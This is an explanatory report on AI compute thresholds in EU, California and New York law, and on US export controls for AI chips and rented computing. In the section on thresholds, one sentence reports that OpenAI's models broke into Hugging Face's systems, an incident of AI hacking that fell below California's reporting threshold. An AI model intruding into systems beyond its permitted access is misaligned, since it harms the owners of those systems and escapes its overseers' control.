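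Many recent models use a "mixture of experts" design, in which each token passes through only part of the model. N is then the number of parameters that each token uses. DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion per token. Training it on 14.8 trillion tokens took about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP. This is less than a tenth of Llama's training compute, although DeepSeek-V3 has more parameters.

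### The thresholds in law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training compute exceeds 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP. In the US, Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set its reporting threshold at 10<sup>26</sup>, and California uses the same number in SB 53, its frontier-model law, in force since January 2026. Llama 3.1 405B's training compute was almost four times the EU threshold but well below California's. With 20,000 H100s at 40% utilisation, a developer would reach 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP in about two weeks and 10<sup>26</sup> in about five months.

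| Measure | Threshold | What the threshold applies to |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP | Everything that adds to a model's capabilities before release, including fine-tuning and the making of synthetic data |
| European Commission guidelines (2025) | 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | A rough sign that a model is general-purpose at all |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked January 2025) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Any model |
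| The same order | 10<sup>23</sup> operations | Models trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA |
| The same order | 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second | The peak speed of a computing cluster in one data centre |
| US AI Diffusion Rule (2025, never enforced) | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | Exports of unpublished model weights |
| California SB 53 | 10<sup>26</sup> operations | The original training run plus later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning |

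The executive order's lower threshold for biological models reflects a judgement that even a small model can be dangerous if it deals with a dangerous subject. The threshold for computing clusters was high, at about 100,000 H100 chips.

A compute threshold on its own has a problem with cost. At 40% utilisation, 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, or $140 million if an hour costs $2. As chips improve, that price falls, and sooner or later the line catches universities and small companies. California's legislature tried to prevent this in SB 1047, an earlier bill, by also requiring that the training had cost more than $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024. SB 53 has a revenue test instead. Any developer that trains a model above 10<sup>26</sup> has some duties, but the heaviest ones fall only on companies that, with their affiliates, took in more than $500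 million in the previous year. New York's RAISE Act uses the same amount. New York and Illinois have both followed California in passing laws on frontier developers, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares. (AEI, the American Enterprise Institute, is a think tank in Washington.)

Revenue is easy to check because companies already report it to auditors and tax authorities. It also roughly indicates how many people use a company's products, and a company that earns $500 million can afford a compliance department. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A laboratory can raise billions from investors and train a very large model before it sells anything, and a revenue test would exempt it from the heaviest duties during that period.

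### One limit in both units

In November 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) limited the computing power that data centres abroad may supply to Chinese companies without a licence. The limit is 12,000,000 TPP at one data centre or across several linked ones, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains that the bureau restricts access because such computing power can train and run advanced models with military and intelligence uses.

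Dividing 12,000,000 by the H100's 15,832 gives about 758 chips. To find out what those chips could train, divide by 16, which turns TPP back into 16-bit operations. The result is 750,000 trillion FLOP a second at peak, or 3 × 10<sup>17</sup> at 40% utilisation. A model at the EU's threshold would then take

10<sup>25</sup> ÷ (3 × 10<sup>17</sup>) ≈ 3.3 × 10<sup>7</sup> seconds

or about 386 days. A model at California's threshold would take more than ten years. A Chinese company that stays under the limit at a single data centre therefore can't train a model of the largest size there in any useful time.

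The limit still allows enough compute to train a good model. DeepSeek reported using 2.79 million H800-hours to train V3. An H800 has the same TPP as an H100, so the limit allows 758 of either, and 758 H800s could repeat all of V3's training in about five months. This is possible because V3 needed so little compute for its quality.

Because the limit is set in TPP rather than in number of chips, it adjusts to new hardware, and a customer can rent 758 H100s but only about 333 B200s. But the total does not include memory. An H200 uses no more of the allowance than an H100, even though it has 43% more memory bandwidth, so a customer who mainly wants to run models gets more out of the allowance by choosing H200s.

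### What training compute misses

The compute needed for a given level of ability keeps falling as developers find better algorithms and data. Epoch AI's researchers estimated in 2024 that it halved about every eight months for language models. At that rate, a developer in October 2026 could match a 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP model from October 2023 with around 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, below even the EU's threshold.

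Anthropic, one of the companies that the thresholds are supposed to catch, used less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations to train most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). That count includes reinforcement learning and other training after the first stage, according to a clarification reported in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, added that outsiders' estimates of the company's training compute had typically been too high, and that algorithmic progress has dominated recent growth in capabilities.

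Under SB 53, a model trained with less than 10<sup>26</sup> operations is not a frontier model, however capable it is. Anthropic has said that many of its models used "considerably less" than that. In a reply to backslashN, the commenter Vladimir Nesov pointed out that this statement leaves room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more. Anthropic would count as a frontier developer if even one of its models exceeded the threshold, which seems likely. If only the largest models did, California's threshold misses the models just below them, some of which were probably the best in the world a few months earlier. The EU's threshold is ten times lower and may well cover those models, but Anthropic has not said how much compute they used.

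backslashN raised a worry about international agreements. Some proposals assume that inspectors can find every cluster large enough to train a dangerous model, which would make better algorithms safe to publish. But a site with 10,000 H100s is about the smallest that satellites can reliably detect, and it could perform 10<sup>26</sup> operations in under ten months and 10<sup>25</sup> in about a month. If frontier models need fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, a hidden site could train one.

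Distillation is a more direct way to stay under a compute threshold. A developer has a large model write answers and then trains a smaller model to imitate them. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by DeepSeek's much larger R1. The resulting model outscored OpenAI's o1-mini on several mathematics and coding tests. Alibaba had used roughly 3.5 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to train the original model, and the extra training probably added less than 1%.

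The EU counts the computing used to write such examples, but this is small too. Training the teacher takes far more, and that doesn't count towards the student's total. DeepSeek also wouldn't have become responsible for the model under the Commission's guidelines, which treat a company that modifies someone else's model as its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 explicitly addressed distillation. It covered a student of a frontier model if the student's own training had cost over $5 million, which would still have left out most cheap copies.

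Developers can also improve a model's answers after training by letting it reason for longer. Writing a token takes about 2 FLOP per parameter, so a model that writes 20,000 tokens of reasoning before a 200-token answer uses about 100 times the compute of one that answers at once. It is often much better at hard problems, but its training compute is the same. Thresholds on training compute don't count this extra compute, but limits on chips and rented computing power can restrict it because they apply to the hardware regardless of its use.

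### Perplexity and other yardsticks

If compute is a fading proxy for capability, regulators might do better to measure something nearer to capability itself. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed such a measure in November. Jakub Pachocki is OpenAI's chief scientist, and the measure shows how well a model predicts text it has not seen before. If the model gave the correct tokens probabilities p<sub>1</sub>, p<sub>2</sub> and so on up to p<sub>n</sub>, its loss is

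L = −(ln p<sub>1</sub> + ln p<sub>2</sub> + … + ln p<sub>n</sub>) ÷ n

and its perplexity is e<sup>L</sup>. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. Lower is better. Pachocki suggested that laboratories adopt common limits based partly on this number, and that each should promise not to cross a limit until it can understand and monitor its models well enough.

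Perplexity has an advantage over compute because it falls when a better algorithm gets more out of the same chips, while the amount of compute doesn't change. OpenAI published perplexity scores for 13 of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on a fixed set of text from its own codebase. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the scores. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, seven times as fast.

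The same data show that perplexity can miss large gains in capability. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little in perplexity, though they came out almost three years apart. GPT-5.2 was far more capable, and he attributes nearly all of OpenAI's progress in those years to later stages of training and to reasoning. Perplexity measures only the first stage, pretraining, so a limit on it set in 2023 would have missed the whole shift to reasoning models. A compute threshold that includes reinforcement learning would at least have counted the computation that went into them.

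Kaplan objected that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable, that developers could easily game it, and that limiting it would push them towards more reinforcement learning. The last point seems the most serious, since a company limited in one kind of training will spend more on the other. Kaplan still published Anthropic's own figures and called loss an excellent research tool.

Comparing companies' models is also difficult. Each company splits text into tokens in its own way, and a long token is harder to guess than a short one, so two equally good models can get different scores per token. Measuring per character would fix that, but choosing the test text is a harder problem. OpenAI's comes from private code, which no outsider can check, but if a regulator published a test text, developers could train on it. The philosopher Toby Ord also suggests that the recent acceleration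 may be an artefact of the measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but notes that OpenAI admits it has little test data.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, would measure compute by company instead of by model. They would limit the total compute a company uses to make its models more capable, but leave it free to use more for safety research and serving customers. This limit would cover the experiments that take up much of a laboratory's research computing and that a threshold for a single model can leave out. Someone would have to decide which experiments count. Westover and Sheffield expect companies to relabel their work, so they would rather wrongly include some harmless activities than miss some that improve capabilities. The simplest version would count everything an AI company does, but it would penalise safety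 work.

California may move away from thresholds for some purposes. The recommendations in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) include baseline standards for all AI companies and a state power to cap the use of AI to design its own successors. Such a cap would limit an activity and could apply to a model of any size.

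### Compute as a first filter

Unlike these alternatives, compute works well for deciding whom to watch before a model exists, when there are no test results, users or revenue from it. A developer knows roughly how much compute a run will take, because it has to reserve the chips. Almost every company can easily tell that it is far below 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP and that the law doesn't apply to it. Perplexity can't replace compute here, because a small firm would have to run a standard test to learn the same thing.

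Algorithmic progress is also a weaker argument against using compute as a measure than it first appears. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains that many new methods help little in small training runs but a great deal in large ones. In its invented example, a method makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10<sup>20</sup> FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10<sup>25</sup>. To the extent that real methods behave like this, the companies with the most compute gain the most from each discovery, so compute remains a good guide to which companies lead. It is a worse guide to which models are dangerous, because a model well behind today's leaders may be able to do what worried legislators two years ago.

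Legislators would have to raise the threshold as training runs grow if it is meant to cover only the leading companies, but lower it as algorithms improve if it is meant to cover every model with a given dangerous ability. The European Commission can change the EU's threshold, and SB 53 requires a state department to review its definitions every year, but neither law settles which of these two purposes the threshold serves.

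A compute threshold can be crude if other tests follow it. Under the AI Act, a company whose model is over the threshold may argue that the model poses no systemic risk. The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk because of its abilities or reach, for example if it has 10,000 registered business users. SB 53 also has other tests. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems, the state said that the incident did not meet the law's threshold for reporting (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The reporting threshold concerns the type of incident, so lowering the compute threshold alone would not have changed the result.

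The Commission's power to designate smaller models is the best available response to distillation and better algorithms, but the Commission can use it only on models it knows about. A developer that trains a model with less than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has no duty to notify the Commission, which may first learn of the model from a benchmark score or an accident.

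## Export licences for AI chips

In the United States, a chip's specifications determine whether the export rules cover it as an AI chip. Whether a sale needs a licence, and whether the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is likely to grant one, also depends on the chip's destination, the buyer, the buyer's owners and the intended use.

BIS gets its powers from the Export Control Reform Act, which Congress passed in 2018 as part of that year's defence bill. The Act lets BIS list sensitive goods, require licences for them and punish violations. It also exempts BIS from the usual duty to publish a draft rule and invite comments before acting. BIS cited that exemption in the Federal Register when it issued the H200 rule of January 2026, which took effect on the day of publication. The exemption is one reason the chip rules have changed so often, since an administration can reverse its predecessor's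 policy, or its own, as soon as it publishes a new rule.

### One shipment, step by step

Suppose Nvidia wants to sell 10,000 H200s to a Chinese internet company that will install them in Shenzhen. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, but US law still applies to them because of the foreign direct product rule. This rule places a foreign-made chip under the Export Administration Regulations, the main US export rules, if its maker used certain American technology, software or equipment and the chip meets the definition of a controlled item. Nearly every advanced foundry uses American equipment, so the rule covers almost all advanced AI chips, including those that Chinese companies design and order from Taiwan. The US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) used an earlier version in 2020 to cut Huawei off from TSMC.

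Nvidia then classifies the chip under a control code, which is 3A090 for AI chips and 4A090 for computers that contain them. The H200's TPP puts it in the upper tier of 3A090. The licence requirement also depends on the destination. BIS sorts countries into groups, and China is in Country Group D:5, which covers countries under a US arms embargo. Exporting an H200 to any of them requires a licence.

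An exporter may also need a licence because of who the buyer is. BIS keeps an Entity List of foreign companies, institutes and people that it considers a risk to US security or foreign policy. Exporters need a licence to send them the items named in their entry, which often means everything the regulations cover. BIS tends to add names in batches, and in December 2024 it added 140 in one rule, most of them connected with Chinese chipmaking, according to Friedman and O'Casey's (2024) note to their law firm's clients, *U.S. Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing Items, Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*. For some listed companies, BIS also applies a broader foreign direct product rule, which covers foreign goods that the regulations would not otherwise reach.

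Nvidia must also find out who ultimately owns the buyer. A company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China counts as Chinese wherever it operates. Finally, Nvidia must ask how the buyer will use the chips, because separate rules require a licence for military, intelligence and weapons purposes.

Nvidia files its application online, and BIS sends it to the Departments of Defense, State and Energy, which have 30 days to recommend approval or refusal. If they disagree, a committee chaired by a Commerce official decides. A department that disagrees with the decision can appeal to more senior officials, then to cabinet members and finally to the president. The rules allow 90 days for the whole process, not counting time BIS spends waiting for information from the applicant. BIS can refuse the sale, return the application without a decision, or approve the sale, usually with conditions.

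After approval, a laboratory in the United States tests a sample of the chips, and then Nvidia ships the order. Nvidia must keep its records for five years. BIS can send officers to check that the chips are at the location given in the licence, but in China the officers need the commerce ministry's cooperation.

The table shows how the result changes with the buyer of the same chip under the rules in force since November 2026.

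| Buyer of an H200 | Licence needed? |
|---|---|
| Chinese company in China | Yes. Case-by-case review if the sale meets the January 2026 conditions, otherwise a presumption of denial |
| Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company | Yes, with a presumption of denial |
| Malaysian company in Malaysia | Yes, since November 2026 |
| American cloud company in Malaysia | No, if the exporter reports the sale |
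| Japanese company in Japan | No |

The last three rows assume that the data centre does not provide large amounts of computing to Chinese companies, since doing so has its own licence requirement.

A Chinese company has a better chance of a licence for a data centre in Shenzhen than for one in Malaysia, because the January 2026 policy covers only chips going to users in China or Macau. The policy also covers only exports from the United States. Chips shipped directly from Taiwan to China still face a presumption of denial, so Nvidia has to bring them to the United States first. This makes the laboratory test possible and lets the US government take a share of the sale.

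### Wider and wider controls, 2022 to 2025

The first controls were letters that BIS sent to Nvidia and AMD in August 2022, telling them they needed licences to sell their best data-centre chips to China. BIS can send these "is-informed" letters without writing a rule, but each one binds only the company that receives it. The October 2022 rule extended the requirement to all exporters, with a presumption of denial.

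A year later, in October 2023, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) closed two gaps in the rules. Nvidia had redesigned chips to fit under the limits, and Chinese companies could still get restricted chips through subsidiaries abroad or from dealers in third countries. The new rule covered the redesigned chips. It also required licences for sales to more than 40 other countries, including Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Vietnam, and to companies with Chinese parents anywhere. BIS reviewed sales to most of the newly added countries more leniently than sales to China. It said its aim was to restrict China's ability both to buy advanced chips and to make them.

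The Biden administration's last step, in January 2025, was the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended licensing to the whole world and sorted countries into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, such as Japan, Britain and the Netherlands, could buy freely. China, Russia and the other arms-embargoed countries remained barred from buying. Each of the other 120 or so countries would have had a quota of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s a year for one customer would not have counted towards the quota.

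Large cloud companies could become exempt from the national quotas by accepting limits on where they located their computing power. An American company with this exemption had to keep at least half of its AI computing power in the United States and no more than 7% in any one middle-tier country. The aim was to stop chips from being diverted through third countries and to keep the largest training clusters in the United States and a few allied countries.

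Critics objected that the middle tier included Switzerland, Poland, Israel, India and Singapore, and that countries facing a quota would turn to Chinese suppliers. Huawei had few chips to spare for export in 2025, so the second objection was more convincing as a prediction about later years. The first was harder to answer, because a quota for Poland, a member of both NATO and the EU, did little more to keep chips from China than a licence requirement for suspicious buyers would have done.

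In May 2025, just before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. The replacement took 18 months. Meanwhile the old text remained in the regulations, and Morrison Foerster says it was unclear which parts still applied, because some had restated earlier BIS guidance. In August 2026 the chairman of the House Select Committee on China (2026) was still asking BIS to clarify that a related rule on foundries' checks of their customers remained in effect.

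### The H20 ban and its reversal

The Trump administration was at first stricter towards China than its predecessor. In April 2025 it informed Nvidia by letter that exporting the H20 chip to China would require a licence. Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion as a result, mostly for stock and orders it could no longer use.

In July the government reversed itself and promised to grant licences. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade deal in which China would resume supplying rare-earth magnets. Officials also argued that sales would keep Chinese developers from switching to Huawei. By then China's government was discouraging companies from buying the H20, and Nvidia sold very few.

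The episode weakened the claim that chip licences are purely a matter of security, because the H20 was no less dangerous in July, when the United States wanted magnets, than it had been in April. A government may reasonably trade one security interest for another, and magnets are used in missiles and fighter jets. But once a government has bargained over one export control, other governments can expect to bargain over the next.

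President Trump went further in December 2025, announcing that Nvidia could sell the H200, which has more than six times the TPP of the H20. The January 2026 rule set the terms. In a House hearing that week, lawmakers and expert witnesses played down fears that China was about to overtake the United States in AI, but all warned that wider access to American chips could strengthen China's AI and military, according to Nextgov's *Lawmakers worry over new rule that will allow sales of Nvidia’s H200* (2026). Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said that unrestricted sales would probably let China win.

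### The January 2026 conditions

An applicant that wants case-by-case review has to certify several things, and BIS may still refuse.

The first condition caps a product's sales to China at 50% of its sales to customers in the United States. The introduction to the Federal Register notice states the cap in units and the rule itself uses total TPP, but the two are equivalent for a single product. Sales count from the product's US launch to the date of the application, so a chip that has sold well for two years has a large allowance, while a chip designed only for China has none. The notice also limits the policy to chips already on sale in the United States when the rule came out. Together these provisions exclude any new chip like the H20, which was made only to comply with an export rule.

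The exporter promises not to delay American orders for any of its advanced chips, and not to divert foundry capacity from any similar or better chip for American users. The foundry condition is demanding as written, because TSMC makes the H200 and the newer Blackwell chips with closely related processes. It is also hard to check, because BIS would have to know what TSMC would have made instead, and the main evidence comes from the company that wants to sell.

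Independent testing is easier to verify, since the American laboratory chooses the sample itself. BIS can disqualify a laboratory at any time and for any reason, and the exporter then loses case-by-case review until it finds another laboratory. The test confirms what the chips can do but not where they go or who uses them.

The rule relies on the customer to control how the chips are used after export. The buyer must describe its physical security and how it screens its own users, and the exporter passes this on to BIS. Military and intelligence users may not receive the chips or have remote access to them. BIS says it will "routinely confirm" the certifications by whatever methods it finds appropriate, but the rule sets no schedule for inspecting Chinese data centres. This is the weakest part of the system, because American officials can test a chip before it leaves but afterwards depend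 largely on a Chinese company's assurances and a Chinese ministry's permission to inspect.

### Approvals and deliveries

Export licences are normally confidential, and for months outsiders could only guess how many the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had granted. On 19 November 2026, Brian Mast, chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power under the Export Control Reform Act to publish the records. The committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports that companies had asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and that BIS had approved more than 879,000. J News Network's *House panel releases records* (2026) gives the exact figure as 879,868 chips in 21 applications, an average of about 42,000 chips per application.

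Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US approved sales to China of nearly 900,000 Nvidia H200 and AMD MI325X chips, according to *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. Tencent's share was 150,000 chips, Alibaba's 75,000, Baidu's 43,000 and the carmaker BYD's 4,000. These four companies account for 31% of the total, and all four are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies. Chris McGuire, a former US official, called this astonishing and questioned whether the Commerce Department had carried out a serious security review.

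The criticism has force because two departments of the same government, one of which reviews the other's licences, have judged the same companies very differently. But the Pentagon's list and the Entity List have different legal effects. Being on the Pentagon's list doesn't in itself require or rule out an export licence, and the H200 rule uses a separate definition of a military user. Some of the buyers also joined the Pentagon's list only after BIS had approved their licences, according to Inquisitr's *House panel details 879,868 approved Nvidia and AMD chips for China* (2026).

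Epoch AI's estimates imply that Chinese companies owned about a million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. If all the approved chips had arrived, they would have raised that total by more than 80%, counting each H200 as one H100-equivalent and each MI325X as slightly more.

Few of the approved chips have reached China. The records are labelled "Approved, not shipped", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). In May 2026 Reuters reported that about ten companies had clearance but had received no deliveries, and in July Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told Congress that there had been "very few". Reuters has since reported that several large Chinese internet companies received about 10,000 H200s each. If "several" means five, that is about 50,000 chips, or about 6% of those approved.

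Nvidia told Reuters that it has since stopped shipping H200s to China. Its forecast for the quarter ending in January 2027 assumes no revenue from data-centre computing there, according to secwatch.observer's *Nvidia Q3 FY27 revenue $115.8B, up 103% YoY* (2026). China's own limits on buying Nvidia chips explain much of the shortfall, so the low deliveries are weak evidence of how strict the American conditions were. BIS licences usually last several years, and unused approvals could still lead to shipments if both governments and Nvidia allowed it.

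### Licences for five more countries

The replacement for the Diffusion Rule took effect on 19 November 2026. It restores the licence requirements for the country groups that the October 2023 rule covered and adds Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau of Industry and Security sees an "unacceptable risk of diversion". The Commerce Secretary can add more countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

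The rule makes an exception for buyers that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in the United States, as long as the exporter reports the sale. BIS can investigate and fine these companies at home, so it has less need to vet each sale abroad. The exception also gives them a commercial advantage, because Microsoft, for example, can fill a data centre in Malaysia with chips without waiting for the licence that a Malaysian, Japanese or German competitor there would need. American companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and the exception will tend to increase their share in these five countries.

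The same rule rescinds most of the Diffusion Rule, including the worldwide licence requirement and the quotas. Morrison Foerster points out that it keeps the worldwide reach of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips, so a foreign-made chip is still subject to US law wherever it goes, even if many sales need no licence. Both administrations worried about chips and computing power moving through third countries. The Trump administration's approach covers far fewer countries, which spares Poland and Switzerland, but it relies on BIS to notice when the trade moves to a country the rule doesn't cover.

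BIS has threatened countries that tolerate evasion of the controls. It may restrict imports from them, require licences for more chips, downgrade their status in the export rules or put their companies on the Entity List. These threats may work on Malaysia and Thailand because they export heavily to the United States. China's government called the controls "economic coercion", according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

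The government has not been clear about its own policy. The day after the rule took effect, Trump told reporters, "We're not allowing data centers to go into other countries". The rule allows data centres abroad, subject to licences. Trump also said he had not yet briefed his officials on the idea. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed the writing. An agency rarely announces that others wrote its regulation. BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027, so the details may change again.

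### Smuggling and the people who look for it

Nobody knows how many chips reach China illegally. Researchers at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, estimated in 2025 that smugglers had taken between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The range is wide because the evidence comes from court cases, dealers' advertisements and interviews, which cover an unknown share of the trade. The middle estimate for 2024 is still well above the number of H200s known to have reached China under licence in 2026. The *Financial Times* reported that Chinese dealers sold at least $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in the three months after the H20 ban.

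BIS has a small staff and budget for an agency that polices exports of everything from machine tools to aircraft parts. In 2025 it had about 600 staff and a budget of $191 million, which Congress raised to $235 million for 2026. For years it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. By comparison, NVIDIA reported data-centre revenue of $107.6 billion for the three months to October 2026, which equals BIS's entire 2026 budget about every five hours.

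A deliberate violation can bring up to 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine. Civil penalties, which don't require proof of intent, can reach about $375,000 per violation or twice the value of the deal, whichever is higher. Because these penalties are severe, the risk to a smuggler depends mostly on the chance of getting caught.

In November 2026 the Commerce and Justice Departments said that prosecutors had charged 17 defendants in six investigations since Trump returned to office, over alleged smuggling of chips worth billions of dollars. They also said that export penalties had risen eighteen-fold compared with the Biden administration, but gave neither the amounts nor the periods compared (Department of Justice, 2026). BIS fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, and eighteen times that alone would be $5.4 billion, so the claim probably rests on a narrower comparison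 than total fines. The number of defendants is stronger evidence of enforcement effort, though charges are not convictions. The House Select Committee still concludes that gaps in policy and enforcement have kept the United States from making full use of China's dependence on foreign technology.

### Megaspeed

The largest known case involves Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore. It reportedly agreed $12 billion of deals with Nvidia, and some of the chips may have gone to China (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

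According to the two departments, Commerce noticed suspicious activity and opened an investigation in 2024. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of sales to Megaspeed, and Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police inspected Megaspeed's premises and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

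Little more became public until November 2026, when Jensen Huang stepped down as Nvidia's chief executive after press reports of, among other things, a relationship with Alice Huang. Democrats on two House committees then asked Lutnick to say by 1 December whether Nvidia had contacted the investigators and whether anyone had halted the inquiry. The departments' statement doesn't accuse Nvidia or any official of wrongdoing, and the Democrats' questions are not evidence of any.

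On 8 December, *DOJ Targets Alleged NVIDIA Chip Pipeline to China Involving Megaspeed* (Chastain, 2026) reported a new indictment. It accuses three people of conspiring to divert servers with Nvidia chips to China, allegedly for Megaspeed and its customers. No court has yet tested the allegations.

While Megaspeed was buying chips, a sale to a Singaporean company needed no licence unless the seller knew of a Chinese parent or a forbidden use, so BIS had no application to review and had to find the problem afterwards. Under the November 2026 rule, BIS would see such a sale in advance, along with the buyer's ownership. But its staff of about 600 may not be able to examine those applications closely, because each new licence requirement also adds to their paperwork.

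### Location checks and the defence bill

Since BIS can't visit every data centre, some legislators want chips to have built-in location verification. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to include it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill as a way to ensure that sensitive technology reaches its intended destination.

One method of checking a chip's location uses the speed of light. A trusted server sends a message to the chip, which signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the reply arrives within 4 milliseconds, the chip must be within 400 kilometres of the server. If the server is in Singapore, the chip can't be in China. The check gives only a rough area, and a slow reply may be due to a slow network, but inspectors can still use the results to decide which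 sites to visit first.

Nvidia has opposed mandatory tracking and remote "kill switches", arguing that hackers could exploit them and foreign buyers would lose trust in American chips. A location check doesn't need a kill switch, and Nvidia has developed optional software that can show where its chips are. The concern about trust is more serious, because China's government has already questioned Nvidia about possible tracking in its H20 chip. Location checks also don't stop Chinese customers from renting chips in approved locations.

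Congress may soon settle the matter through its annual defence bill. The negotiated text, the House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on 8 December 2026. It includes the Chip Security Act, the AI Overwatch Act and the Match Act, which deals with chipmaking equipment, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). The text was due before the House Rules Committee the next day, after which it needs final votes in both chambers, according to Techkoll's Swedish news report *Förslag till amerikansk försvarslag innehåller tre lagar om chipexport till Kina* (2026). Bloomberg expects it to pass within days with bipartisan support.

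The House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 2 in January 2026 to approve a version of the AI Overwatch Act that would let Congress block exports of AI chips to adversaries and would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for two years, according to Axios' *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee* (2026). The bill would also write security requirements from the H200 rule into law, according to the committee's *Chairman Mast, HFAC, advances AI Overwatch Act* (2026), so BIS could no longer drop them by issuing a new rule.

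The power to block may matter less than it sounds. Congress has a similar power over arms sales but has never stopped one with it, and a president can veto its resolutions. The fixed terms would constrain an administration more. An amendment that Mast drafted in June, published by the House of Representatives (2026), defines allied countries by the export rules as they stood on 1 January 2026, so that an administration could not change who counts as an ally by editing a list.

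## Controls on rented computing power and on AI models

A Chinese company that can't buy H200s may still be able to rent them. Its engineers in Shenzhen could, for example, log in to a data centre in Malaysia, upload their code and data, train a model there, and download the weights. The chips stay in Malaysia, and until November 2026 the American rules on moving chips seldom applied to such an arrangement.

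Access to AI models raises the same difficulty. When someone in Canada asks Anthropic's Claude a question, the answer crosses the border but the model stays on a server. In 2026 the US government extended export controls to rented chips through a published rule, and to models through a private letter to Anthropic that it withdrew after 18 days.

### Why renting was not an export

The Export Administration Regulations cover goods, software and technology. They can require a licence when one of these leaves the United States, moves between foreign countries, or changes its use or user within a foreign country. Renting out computing capacity is a service, and BIS concluded in a January 2009 advisory opinion that the regulations did not cover it. BIS reaffirmed that position in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*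 (2026). BIS also took the view that a company exported nothing by letting foreigners use a program on its American server, as long as they could not download the program and received no code, licence key or controlled technology.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) adds a third opinion, from 2011, and notes that companies widely rely on all three, which are still on BIS's website.

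This position did little harm in 2009, when cloud customers mostly rented ordinary processors, but it left a gap once BIS restricted AI chips. From October 2023, a Chinese company's Malaysian subsidiary needed a licence to buy one H100 but could rent thousands in Malaysia without a licence. In May 2025, BIS warned that supplying chips to train models for Chinese companies could require a licence, but only if the supplier knew the models would be used for weapons or military intelligence.

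*U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reports that Megaspeed, the Singaporean company at the centre of the largest smuggling investigation, is also suspected of selling Chinese companies remote access to American chips. Sending restricted chips to China without a licence was a crime, but renting them out to ordinary Chinese businesses was generally allowed, according to BIS's published opinions.

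The Remote Access Security Act, a bill still pending at the end of June 2026, would amend the Export Control Reform Act so that BIS could regulate remote access to controlled items directly. Mayer Brown treats the bill as a sign that legislators think BIS currently lacks this power. That inference is fair but not strong, since legislators sometimes write bills to confirm powers an agency may already have.

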